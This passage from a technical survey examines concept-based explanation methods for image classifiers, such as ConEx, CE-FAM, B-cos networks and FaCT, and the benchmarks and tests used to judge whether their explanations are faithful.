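In a second test, they corrected 99.8 per cent of the detector's mistakes by adding or removing concepts. They had chosen concepts with a strong influence and pushed them to extreme values, so this mainly shows that the directions can change the detector's answer, not that those concepts caused the mistakes. Equally large changes in random directions would have been a useful comparison.

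### Dependence on outside models and vocabularies

An explanation from CE-FAM or ConEx depends on models other than the classifier. If CLIP cannot distinguish two concepts, CE-FAM's side network cannot learn the difference. Kuroki and Yamasaki found that CLIP tends to respond to whatever is most prominent in a picture, which makes finer details hard to predict. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a stronger model of the same kind, improved the regions, so an explanation can change even when the classifier stays the same.

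ConEx depends on GroundedSAM for its outlines and on a language model for its concepts. Elisha and colleagues warn that social biases in the language model could end up in the explanations. A list of attributes for "nurse", for example, might describe a stereotype that the classifier never learned.

The vocabulary has no obvious right size. Kuroki and Yamasaki report that irrelevant concepts add noise when the vocabulary is too large. Elisha and colleagues tried a stricter filter, which left 1,022 concepts, and a looser one, which left 5,835. Both made the final maps less faithful in tests that hide or reveal parts of the image.

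ConEx's coverage check also favours parts of the object, because snow or a watermark beside an animal doesn't cover any of it. If the classifier relies on the snow, a map that leaves it out is less faithful and could make a flawed classifier look sound, though Elisha and colleagues consider it an advantage that their maps exclude spurious correlations. Even on the object, the ImageNet concepts that passed the check covered only 37 per cent of the area on average.

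### Locating words in a vision transformer

For vision transformers, ConEx finds a direction by averaging the tokens under each outlined region, but it uses the directions only to describe whole classes, not to make maps for individual photographs. Elisha and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot separate the contributions of "yellow beak" and "black eye" when they lie in neighbouring patches, because self-attention mixes the tokens. A small beak may also be split between several patches.

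Other researchers have produced such maps anyway. *Show and Tell* (2025) describes a classifier with a built-in layer of concept maps that works with either design. CE-FAM also makes maps for a vision transformer, and its regions matched human-marked areas much better than those of single neurons. The limit in ConEx therefore looks less fundamental, but the objection still stands, because a map can correctly highlight the beak even when some of the information in the highlighted tokens comes from the wings.

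## Networks built so that concept contributions add up

WWW, CRAFT, LAD, ConEx and CE-FAM all start from a trained classifier that never uses their concepts, so they have to estimate how much each concept mattered. Part of the score often remains unexplained, like the residual in Zhang and colleagues' formula for ICE. The alternative is to change the classifier so that it computes its answer from the concepts, whose contributions can then add up to the logit exactly. But a sum can be exact even when its terms have misleading names or come from the wrong part of the picture, and two older designs have this problem.

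### Concept bottlenecks and prototypes

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. The first part of the network predicts a number for each of a fixed list of concepts, such as "red fruit". The second part, usually a single linear layer, computes the class scores from those numbers alone. The toy bird classifier would be such a model if someone had trained its three neurons to match human labels for red breasts, beaks and branches.

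The first part is still an ordinary deep network, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) notes that nothing in its training ties a concept to a particular area of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported that the learned concepts did not appear to correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this by covering parts of bird photographs. Covering the body part that a concept refers to changed the concept's prediction by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour after they covered the tail, apparently from the head and body. The averages include many attributes that the bird doesn't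 have, for which covering a part should change little. That could explain why both numbers are low, but not why they are nearly equal.

Concepts that usually occur together are a likely cause, since a model can predict one from another. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found that these models can learn to use the right pixels if the training labels are accurate and the concepts don't always co-occur. Bird photographs rarely meet the second condition, because a species' tail and body colours occur together.

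Prototype networks compare parts of a photograph with learned examples. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019. It stores several vectors per class, called prototypes, and compares each one with every cell of the last convolutional layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of the prototypes' highest similarities. The user sees a box around the cells that matched best.

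The box can mislead because each cell also depends on pixels outside the box. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, altered only those outside pixels, choosing the changes that would weaken the match most. The best-matching prototype's activation fell by 23.7 per cent on average, and accuracy on bird species fell from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent. Because the changes were designed to do harm, these drops don't show the typical effect. The researchers partly fixed the problem by hiding random rectangles during training and penalising the network if a prototype's map changed when everything outside the matching region was removed. The activation then fell by only 1.7 per cent, without reducing accuracy on unaltered pictures.

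### Layers that act as one matrix

In both designs, only the last step is an exact sum. Böhle (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, proposed a layer that allows an exact sum all the way down to the pixels. A B-cos neuron scales its weights w to length 1, written ŵ, computes the usual weighted sum of its inputs x, and multiplies it by a power of the cosine of the angle between weights and inputs:

B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

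With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear neuron, and a common choice is B = 2. Suppose B = 2 and the input is (3, 4), which has length 5. The weights (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. The weights (1, 0) give a cosine of 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The output cannot exceed the input's length, and reaches it only when the two directions match. Training for high class scores therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that identify a class.

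For any given picture, the cosine is just a number, so it can be folded into the weights. The second neuron acts as if its weights were (0.6, 0), since 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 1.8. Each layer then acts as a matrix, and multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single one:

f(x) = W_L(x) · … · W_1(x) · x = W(x) · x

A pixel's contribution to a logit is its value times its weight in W(x). A black pixel has the value 0 and would otherwise contribute nothing, so the network receives each colour value v as both v and 1 − v.

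A B-cos network's matrix is readable because the network is under pressure to match the direction of its weights to that of its inputs. An ordinary ReLU network also acts as one matrix for any given picture, apart from its biases, because each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. But Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) argue in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* that people generally can't make sense of that matrix. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies B-cos networks to graphs, likewise says that a ReLU network's weights don't generally show which patterns it responds to.

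B-cos convolutional networks also differ in having no biases. Biases add to the logit without coming from any pixel, and in some small networks that Böhle and colleagues trained with biases, they accounted for most of the gap between the top two classes. Some B-cos networks learned a substitute, in which the edges of the image raised the score of every class and features of the object lowered the scores of the wrong ones. The explanations correctly highlighted the edges, but this was of little use to viewers. Changing the training targets fixed the problem.

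A B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, 0.2 points below the ordinary version. B-cos versions of other convolutional networks scored up to 2 points below their ordinary versions with the same training, and up to 5 points below when trained for longer. The smallest vision transformer lost 10 points, but the large ones lost less than 1.

### FaCT: a dictionary inside the network

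B-cos explanations show which pixels counted, like a heatmap, but not which concepts. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, added the concepts by placing a sparse autoencoder inside a trained B-cos network. It works in three steps:

1. *Encode.* At every position in a chosen layer, the encoder E turns the activations a into concept amounts, u = ReLU(E a). It keeps only the largest few, for example 16 out of 16,384, and sets the rest to zero.
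2. *Rebuild.* The autoencoder adds up the dictionary entries d_k in those amounts, giving ã = Σ_k u_k · d_k.
3. *Continue.* The layers above receive ã instead of a.

CRAFT also rebuilds activations from concepts, but the classifier's own prediction comes from the original activations. In FaCT, the third step discards whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce, so there is no residual. The layers above the dictionary act as one matrix for the picture, so the logit of class c is

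logit_c = Σ_k Σ_p w_k(p) · u_k(p) = Σ_k contribution_k

Here u_k(p) is the amount of concept k at position p, and w_k(p) is its weight for that class in that picture. The layers below also act as a matrix, which splits the concept's total amount among the pixels:

Σ_p u_k(p) = Σ_i v_k(i) · x(i)

where x(i) is a pixel value and v_k(i) is its weight for the concept. The encoder has no biases, because a bias would add an amount of the concept that came from no pixel.

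In a small example with two concepts, one position has 3 units of "red breast" and 4 of "beak". A single B-cos neuron with B = 2 and weights (0.6, 0.8) computes a logit of 5 for "robin". The red breast contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the beak 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The 3 units of "red breast" might consist of 3.5 from pixels on the breast and −0.5 from the background.

The same arithmetic works between layers. In one explanation, an early "curve" concept supplied 2.9 per cent of a later "wheel" concept. Researchers can also split a concept's contribution among the pixels, which gives a relevance map, instead of splitting its amount, which gives a presence map. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two kinds of map in their experiments and show presence maps throughout.

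### Accuracy and consistency

FaCT lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet compared with the B-cos network, in every network and layer that the researchers selected. Any accuracy lost by switching to B-cos layers is additional. Keeping more concepts per position raises accuracy but makes the explanations longer. The dictionary adds less than 0.2 milliseconds per picture.

To check whether a concept means the same thing in different pictures, the researchers devised the C² score. It relies on DINOv2, a vision model that gives similar feature vectors to corresponding parts of different images. For each picture I in which concept k is active, they average the DINOv2 vectors of all pixels, weighted by the concept's map, to get one vector e_k(I). They then compare these vectors for every pair of pictures:

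consistency_k = Σ_(I≠J) S_k(I) · S_k(J) · cos(e_k(I), e_k(J))

S_k(I) is the concept's activation on picture I, scaled so that the activations add up to 1. The C² score is the average consistency of all concepts minus the consistency of a made-up concept with random maps. The subtraction matters when comparing FaCT with methods like CRAFT, which look for concepts within one class. Random maps had a consistency of about 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but 0.40 within a single class, because photographs of the same thing resemble one another.

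In the last block of a ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, a large improvement on the 0.09 scored by the B-cos network's neurons. The rankings agreed with the ratings in the researchers' user study. But the score uses only the 5 per cent of test pictures that activate a concept most (or ten pictures, if that is more), so it cannot detect a second meaning that appears at weaker activations. It also depends on how DINOv2 measures similarity.

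Results for other sparse autoencoders are a reason not to rely on one score. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained 27 of them on the activations of three vision models. All reproduced the activations well, but this did not make their entries interpretable. One of the interpretability scores, like C², measures the similarity of the pictures that activate an entry. For another, a language model uses captions of image patches to guess what an entry detects, then predicts its activation on other patches. The two scores did not correlate. However, the captions lose visual detail, and nine of the autoencoders were not very sparse, with about half their entries active at once. The study did not test FaCT or C², but a dictionary that does well on C² could still do badly on a test of prediction.

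### Deleting concepts

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance from 400 pictures in 50 classes. Ranking concepts by contribution made the logit and accuracy fall faster than ranking them by gradient or Sobol index, especially in early layers.

The baselines were weak, however. Gradient times activation would have been a fairer comparison than the gradient alone. Sobol indices need many random trials, and with thousands of concepts the researchers could run only 4 sampling rounds, where CRAFT uses 32. Even 4 rounds took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image. The test does show that contributions take far less computation than Sobol indices when the dictionary is large.

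In the early layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a small set of concepts is active in every picture and contributes to every decision. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent the average activations, which a dictionary without biases has no other way to store. When they repeated the test without deleting these concepts, accuracy no longer collapsed, and contributions still gave the best ranking.

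Such a concept is unhelpful to a user because it may contribute heavily to "robin" without distinguishing this photograph from any other. One could subtract each concept's average contribution over many pictures. The adjusted contributions would then add up to the difference between this photograph's logit and the average logit, instead of to the logit itself.

### A basketball game classified as volleyball

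All classes in FaCT share one dictionary of concepts, which helps explain why a model confuses one class with another. A DenseNet-121 with a dictionary in its last block classified a photograph of basketball as volleyball. The B-cos heatmaps for the two classes did not explain the error. FaCT found four concepts that contributed to both logits: a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. A fifth contributed only to "volleyball" and a sixth only to "basketball". CRAFT, applied to a ResNet-50 with the same photograph, gave each class its own list of concepts. Both lists seemed to include the floor, but CRAFT did not connect the two entries.

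The shared concepts explain why both logits were high, but not why "volleyball" scored higher. To see that, a user needs the difference between each concept's contributions to the two classes. These differences add up exactly to the gap between the logits. The paper instead gives each contribution as a percentage of its class's positive total, and these percentages can't be subtracted because the totals differ. Böhle and colleagues subtract one class's pixel contribution map from another's to show which parts of an ambiguous picture favour which class.

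FaCT also doesn't name its concepts. The researchers ran CLIP-Dissect on the six concepts and picked the best of its top three suggestions for each. This gave "balls" and "jerseys", but also "rugby" for the person in a sports shirt and "flexible" for the limbs. The two concepts that belonged to one class became "volleyball" and "basketball", names as uninformative as WWW's "tench". Other concepts have no obvious meaning, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues say that faithful contributions don't guarantee interpretable concepts.

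### An exact sum is not yet a cause

In the example with two concepts, the beak contributed 3.2 of the logit's 5 points. Removing the beak changes the input from (3, 4) to (3, 0), which lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.6 and the logit to 1.08, a drop of 3.92 points. Removing only the red breast lowers the logit by 2.44 points, although it contributed 1.8. The two drops add up to 6.36 points, more than the whole logit, because each concept also affects the other's weight.

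The gap can be wider. With weights of (1, 0), the logit for the same input is 1.8 and the beak's contribution is zero. Yet removing the beak would raise the logit to 3, because the input would then point in the same direction as the weights. The Shapley values for this neuron, 2.4 for the red breast and −0.6 for the beak, also add up to 1.8 but divide it differently. The deletion test suggests that FaCT's contributions are a good guide to what matters in real networks, but measuring the effect of a particular concept requires deleting it and running the network again.

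The pixel maps have the same limitation. Every pixel's weight depends on the rest of the picture, so a change outside a map's bright area can strengthen or weaken the concept, as in a prototype network. Sacha and colleagues' test would show how much this matters for FaCT.

FaCT also explains only B-cos networks, so its users have to adopt one. Its makers can reply that the loss of accuracy is small and that they only had to train the dictionary, not retrain the B-cos network. In 2024, Arya and colleagues introduced B-cosification, which converts an ordinary network by changing its layers and training it further. But the converted network has new weights and may make different mistakes. A hospital that wants to know why its current classifier missed a tumour last year would learn little from a decomposition of the converted network, and would still need a method that works on the original.

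## Testing explanations against known answers

Researchers need an answer from outside the explanation to check a concept's name, location and effect, even when contributions add up to the logit exactly, as FaCT's do. To check names, they can use a classifier's output layer, where every neuron has a class label, as Ahn and colleagues did for WWW. To check locations, they can use photographs with segmentation masks, which are outlines people have drawn around objects and parts.

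Contributions are harder to test because annotators can't supply the right answer, which depends on the network as well as the image. Kuroki and Yamasaki had no known answers for CE-FAM's contributions and judged them from examples. The closest substitute for a known answer comes from artificial scenes, where researchers can remove one feature at a time and record how the network's output changes.

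A more basic check is whether a concept ranked as important appears in the photograph at all. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applied it to post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which add a layer of concepts to an already trained network. On bird photographs, the top-ranked concept was present only about 39 per cent of the time. For one American redstart, that concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat was clearly black. The "white throat" score may well have influenced the classification, but it cannot have been detecting a white throat in that picture.

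### Two ways to score a region

The energy-based pointing game measures how much of a map's brightness falls inside the mask:

EPG = Σ_(i,j) in mask R(i, j) / Σ_(all i,j) R(i, j)

R(i, j) is the map's value at one pixel. If a map for "beak" has 3 units of brightness on the beak and 1 on the branch, its score is 0.75. But a map for "bird" that highlights only one eye scores a perfect 1, even though it misses nearly all of the bird. The score also depends on the size of the concept, since a map that is equally bright everywhere scores the fraction of the picture that the mask covers.

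Kuroki and Yamasaki proposed Normalized Region Accuracy (NRA) to deal with both problems. It takes the brightest n per cent of the map's pixels and calculates their intersection over union with the mask. It repeats this for different values of n, plots the results and takes the area under the curve (AUC). Finally, it places that area on a scale between a random map and a perfect one:

NRA = (AUC − AUC_random) / (AUC_perfect − AUC_random)

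Without the last step, normalisation, large concepts would have an advantage. A random map has an area of about 0.31 for a concept that fills half the picture, while even a perfect map reaches only 0.28 for a concept that fills a tenth. With normalisation, a random map scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1 in both cases. Kuroki and Yamasaki count a region as a hit if its NRA is above 0.5.

### CE-FAM's regions against single neurons

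CE-FAM combines many neurons to locate a concept, while CLIP-Dissect and WWW match each concept with single neurons. Kuroki and Yamasaki compared their hit rates on Broden, which has masks for objects, parts, colours and materials, and on ImageNet-S, which has masks for the objects that ImageNet's classes name:

| Test | CLIP-Dissect | WWW | CE-FAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden, ResNet-50, best of four candidates | 0.199 | 0.114 | 0.247 |
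| Broden, ResNet-50, top candidate | 0.105 | 0.048 | 0.149 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-50 | 0.662 | 0.674 | 0.744 |
| Broden, vision transformer, top candidate | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.193 |
| ImageNet-S, vision transformer | 0.045 | 0.038 | 0.783 |

In the first row, each method produced up to four maps per concept, and the researchers scored the one that best matched the mask. A user has no mask to compare maps against, so the second row is closer to real use. In that row, CE-FAM found the right region about one time in seven.

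CE-FAM's advantage on Broden also depends on the kind of concept. In the best-of-four test, its hit rate for objects was 0.436, twice CLIP-Dissect's 0.215. For colours it was 0.114, against 0.270 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.185 for WWW. Kuroki and Yamasaki suggest that a few neurons are enough to represent a colour, and that adding more brings in noise. The averages in the table give the four kinds of concept equal weight, but colours account for more than half of the marked examples. Weighting each kind by its number of examples would put CLIP-Dissect slightly ahead of CE-FAM, at 0.23 against 0.21. Equal weighting is still defensible, because nearly every picture contains several common colours.

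The hit rate also partly measures how many concepts a method can find. If CLIP-Dissect or WWW has no neuron for a concept, that concept counts as a miss in the hit rate but is left out of the average NRA. On a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes, WWW had a higher average NRA than CE-FAM (0.379 versus 0.338) but a lower hit rate (0.091 versus 0.221). WWW's regions were better on average, but it often had no region for a concept.

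The gaps are much smaller on ImageNet-S with a ResNet-50, where the concepts are the classes the network was trained to recognise. Training has concentrated information about each class in the last layer, so a single neuron often does nearly as well as a combination of neurons.

In the vision transformer, single channels failed almost completely. Kuroki and Yamasaki found that the images that most activated a channel had no recognisable theme, and that the channel's map was noisy. CE-FAM's combined maps were more accurate in the transformer than in the ResNet-50. The gap between single channels and combined maps in the transformer is the strongest evidence in the comparison for combining neurons, because it is far too large to come from the choice of candidates or weighting.

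### What a mask leaves out

A mask shows where a person sees an object, which may not be the part of the image the network used. Suppose a classifier recognises boats partly by the water around them. An accurate map of its evidence would include the water and so score lower than a map that covered only the boat.

Kuroki and Yamasaki note that a high pointing-game score indicates that the model relies more on the object than on the background, which people generally consider desirable. But this is a strength of the classifier, not of the explanation, because a good explanation of a classifier that relies on the background should score low.

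Masks can also omit concepts a network has learned. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a FaCT concept for ships' masts, which the annotators had not marked as a part. Another concept responded to the blaze on a dog's face, a finer detail than any of the annotated parts. A test based on those annotations would have counted both concepts as errors.

Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx's final maps with outlines of whole objects. For a ResNet-50, the average intersection over union was 0.76 for ConEx, 0.58 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for IIA, a heatmap method that extends Integrated Gradients to a network's internal layers. ConEx has an advantage in this test because it keeps only concepts whose outlines cover enough of the object. Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that a high score here does not guarantee a better explanation.

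### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion and insertion tests score a heatmap using the network's own output instead of a human outline. The deletion test removes pixels from a photograph, brightest in the heatmap first, and records the probability of the class after each step. If the heatmap marks the important pixels, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred picture and restores pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly and a large area is better.

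Suppose the toy bird classifier has only one other class, "sparrow", whose logit is always 2, and that blacking out a quarter of the picture sets the activations there to zero. The Class Activation Map, [12, 4; −4, −4], ranks the red breast first, then the beak, then the two branch cells. WWW's heatmap, [12, 2; 8, 8], also ranks the breast first but puts the branch cells before the beak. The table shows the probability of "robin" as cells are blacked out.

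| Heatmap | None removed | 1 cell | 2 cells | 3 cells | 4 cells | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class Activation Map | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| WWW | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The branch counts against "robin", so removing it early raises the probability of that class and worsens WWW's score. The deletion test can therefore detect when a heatmap fails to show whether a region counts for or against a class.

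The main objection to these tests is that they produce unnatural pictures. Halfway through a test, half the photograph is black, and the probability may have fallen only because the black shapes themselves disrupt the network's prediction.

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) reject all deletion tests, including those that delete concepts from a network's activations. They argue that no replacement value is certain to remove one feature completely without affecting others. They also cite earlier work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs to hide that it relied on undesirable features when given ordinary inputs. An explanation method that depended on unnatural inputs would not detect this reliance.

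Elisha and colleagues partly answer the objection by repeating their tests with noise, blur and patches from other photographs in place of black. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same, so black shapes alone are unlikely to explain the results. But all these replacements are unnatural to some degree.

Scores also depend on what the researchers delete or insert. ICE scored 0.91 for concept insertion when Akash and colleagues added concepts to a network's activations, but 0.44 when Elisha and colleagues revealed the concepts' regions in the picture. The networks and classes differed too, so such scores are comparable only within one experiment.

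### Removing parts from drawn birds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided unnatural inputs by generating their own images of birds. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which combine into 2,592 possible birds, and randomly chose 50 of these as species. A program drew 50,000 training images and 500 test images, varying the viewpoint, lighting and background objects.

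A program draws each scene, so it can redraw the same bird without its beak. Half of the training images had random parts missing, so the network was trained on birds without beaks. For these images, the correct answer was every species that matched the remaining parts.

To compare different kinds of explanation, Hesse and colleagues convert each one into a score per part, for example by adding up a heatmap's values within the part's outline. They then measure three properties from 0 to 1:

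1. *Correctness.* The program removes one part at a time, and the researchers record how far the logit falls. They compare the ranking of the parts by these falls with the explanation's ranking. The score is ½ + ½ρ, where ρ is the average rank correlation, so an unrelated ranking scores about 0.5.
2. *Completeness.* The parts marked as important should be enough to identify the species. The network should keep its answer when only those parts remain and change it when they are gone. The explanation should also leave out anything whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5 per cent.
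3. *Contrastivity.* The researchers choose two other species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. The explanation for each species should give more weight to the pair that belongs to it. Guessing scores 0.5.

Correctness was the weakest property for most of the methods tested, and it also depended on the network. Grad-CAM scored 0.75 on a VGG16 but 0.55 on a ResNet-50, so a method that works well for one classifier may do little better than chance for another.

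Networks built to be explained scored very differently from one another. A B-cos network's own heatmaps scored 0.69 for correctness, above every method tested on the ordinary ResNet-50. ProtoPNet scored 0.24, which means its ranking of parts tended to be the reverse of the measured one. About a quarter of the image patches in its explanations did not touch any part of the bird.

The measured effects do not fully explain what caused the answer. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time implicitly assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. If a bird's tail and its wings are each enough to identify the species, an explanation that correctly credits both would not match the "known" answer.

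The birds are also much simpler than photographs. The researchers tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned not to rely on them and the results hardly changed. FunnyBirds is therefore most useful for exposing methods that fail even on simple pictures. A high score is weaker evidence that a method will work on a classifier trained on photographs.

### ConEx against ordinary heatmaps

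Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx's final map, which combines all its concepts, with heatmap methods on both kinds of test. Two of these methods, Score-CAM and AblationCAM, are variants of the Class Activation Map that weight neurons differently. Score-CAM masks the picture with each activation map and records the class score, while AblationCAM switches off each neuron and records how far the score falls. In the table, the insertion and deletion columns show ImageNet results on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other three columns show FunnyBirds results. All results are for a ResNet-50. Higher is better in every column except deletion.

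| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 54.0 | 13.3 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.8 | 12.7 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| AblationCAM | 56.3 | 12.4 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score-CAM | 56.9 | 12.0 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| IIA | 58.0 | 9.5 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| ConEx | 59.1 | 8.5 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

ConEx did best in every column, so adding concepts does not have to make a map less faithful. It beat IIA by only about one point on both insertion and deletion. Its correctness score of 0.64 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.28 with the measured effects, compared with 0.12 for Grad-CAM, so even the best method here often ranked the parts in the wrong order.

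The researchers also replaced ConEx's relevance map with other heatmaps on a smaller sample of ImageNet. With Grad-CAM, insertion rose from 54.9 for the heatmap alone to 58.7 inside ConEx, and deletion fell from 12.7 to 8.9. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, gained the most in insertion, from 47.5 to 57.0, while IIA gained only 0.6 points. The heatmaps' insertion scores differed by almost 11 points on their own but by only 2 inside ConEx, so most of the score seems to come from ConEx's concept maps and weights rather than the relevance values that are supposed to measure contribution.

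These weights make the deletion test less independent than it looks. ConEx sets them by blacking out each concept's region, so in effect it runs a coarse deletion test on each photograph before the researchers score its explanation. RISE and Score-CAM also use the class scores of masked pictures but did worse, so masking does not guarantee a high score. Testing ConEx without these weights would show how much they help.

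ConEx had a different advantage on FunnyBirds because the researchers gave it the benchmark's five parts as concepts, while the heatmap methods had no information about the parts. The test therefore measures how well ConEx locates and weighs suitable concepts it is given, but not whether it would have found them itself. On photographs, ConEx gets its concepts from a language model and could miss the ones that matter.

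The choice of competitors also matters. Elisha and colleagues included only the five heatmap methods with the highest insertion scores. This excluded Integrated Gradients, which scored 49.1. But in the original FunnyBirds study, Integrated Gradients scored 0.86 for completeness, 0.59 for correctness and 0.98 for contrastivity on a ResNet-50. Its completeness and contrastivity scores are higher than ConEx's. The comparison is approximate because the two papers' results don't match exactly; Grad-CAM's contrastivity, for example, was 0.78 in the original study and 0.68 in the later one. Even so, one of the worst methods for insertion was among the best on FunnyBirds, so the two tests must measure different things.

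### Known answers on photographs

FunnyBirds provides known effects for five bird parts. To get similar effects for photographs, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, used pictures in which the concepts were already outlined. They blacked out a concept in 100 pictures that contained it and recorded the average fall in the probability of a class. They did this for 26 facial attributes in CelebA, using human outlines, and for 103 concepts in COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, using outlines from GroundedSAM.

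They tested their own method, also called Hide and Seek, against these answers. It needs no access to the classifier's inner workings. It finds the parts of a picture that best match a phrase according to SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, then hides them and records the fall in the class probability. For each concept in a picture, the user gets a name, a region and a contribution. The table shows rank correlations with the known answers. The post-hoc bottleneck model here used SigLIP to recognise its concepts.

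| Method | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, vision transformer | COCO-Stuff, ResNet-18 | COCO-Stuff, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck model | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The winning method hides a region and records the fall in probability, which is also how the known answers were produced. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity could inflate their method's score, and ran another experiment to address the concern. TCAV is also at a disadvantage because it measures the effect of a small step along a concept direction rather than the effect of removing the concept.

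The low correlations may be more informative than the ranking. Hide and Seek performs almost the same operation as the reference measurement, but the correlation between them was at most 0.62 and sometimes about 0.3. They use different photographs, outline concepts differently and fill hidden areas differently, and Hide and Seek also lowers the scores of concepts with inconsistent effects. If these choices change the order of the concepts that much, the reference ranking is only one of several reasonable answers.

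Planting a concept in the training data gives a firmer answer, because the researchers control how useful the concept is to the network. De Santis and colleagues did this by adding coloured letters to pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. A network may ignore a useful cue, so they still had to infer from the network's accuracy how much it relied on the letters. A planted concept is also likely to be more obvious than the concepts people most need explained.

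### Checks with random networks and random explanations

Sometimes researchers don't know the right answer but do know that one explanation must be worse than another. Adebayo and colleagues used this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), where they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether its heatmaps changed. Some methods produced almost the same heatmaps, so those heatmaps could not have depended much on what the network had learned. Fel and colleagues ran the same kind of check by applying CRAFT to a network with random weights.

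Passing this check is a minimum requirement. WWW's toy heatmap would pass, since it would change if the weights changed, but it shows the branch as support for "robin".

Kumar and Ahuja used randomisation to check the tests themselves. They took the last layer of a ResNet-50 and built an explanation that had to be perfect, because its concept directions and importance scores were the layer's own weights. They then made a second explanation with random scores, and a third with random scores and directions. A sound test should give the first explanation a perfect result and the other two progressively worse ones.

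Kumar and Ahuja checked the tests that come with ICE and ConceptSHAP. ICE's test rebuilds the activations from the concepts and runs the rest of the network on them. ConceptSHAP's test trains a small extra network to do the rebuilding. The first two columns below show how often the rebuilt activations led to the same top class as the original ones. The last column shows the error in the class probabilities, from 0 to 1, measured with Kumar and Ahuja's own test, SURF.

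| Explanation | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test | SURF error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9% | 0 |
| Random scores | 100% | 9% | 0.86 |
| Random scores and directions | 3% | 98% | 0.88 |

ICE's test did not detect the random scores because it depends only on the rebuilt activations, not on the scores. LAD's accuracy score has the same limitation. A method could therefore pass either test while reporting completely wrong contributions. ConceptSHAP's test gave far better results for random directions than for perfect ones.

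SURF multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance score, adds up the results for each class and compares the totals with the network's output. This is roughly what a reader does with a list of concepts and scores. SURF does well in the check, but the check favors it, because the perfect explanation has exactly the form that SURF is designed for. Still, the check shows that SURF responds to wrong scores, unlike the other two tests.

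Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven methods on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. Each method used five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error, 0.20. ICE's error was 0.63, and CRAFT's was 0.88, about the same as a random explanation's. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network.

That conclusion is too strong for CRAFT. Its importance scores are Sobol indices, which measure shares of variance and are not meant to add up to a logit. It also learns its concepts from pictures of one class, while SURF uses them to predict that class's logit for pictures of every class. In the same experiment, CRAFT's explanations still led to the network's top class 91 per cent of the time. The result does show that a reader cannot reconstruct the network's class probabilities by adding up CRAFT's scores.

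ICE's contributions add up to the logit only if they include the residual, which SURF leaves out because users never see it as a concept. SURF currently works only for the last layer, where the network itself computes a weighted sum.

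## What people can do with these explanations

SURF adds up the scores on a list of concepts, as a careful reader might. To find out what real readers do, researchers show people explanations and ask them questions. Depending on the question, a study may measure whether people like an explanation, recognise the concepts in it, or can predict what the classifier will do.

Suppose a participant sees the joint explanation for the toy robin: red breast, top left, +3; beak, top right, +1; branch, along the bottom, −2. Calling the explanation clear is liking. Seeing that the example images for the beak neuron all show beaks is recognition. Working out that the logit for "robin" would rise without the branch is prediction. Diagnosing a fault, such as reliance on a watermark, takes the same kind of understanding as prediction, because both require knowing what the classifier relies on.

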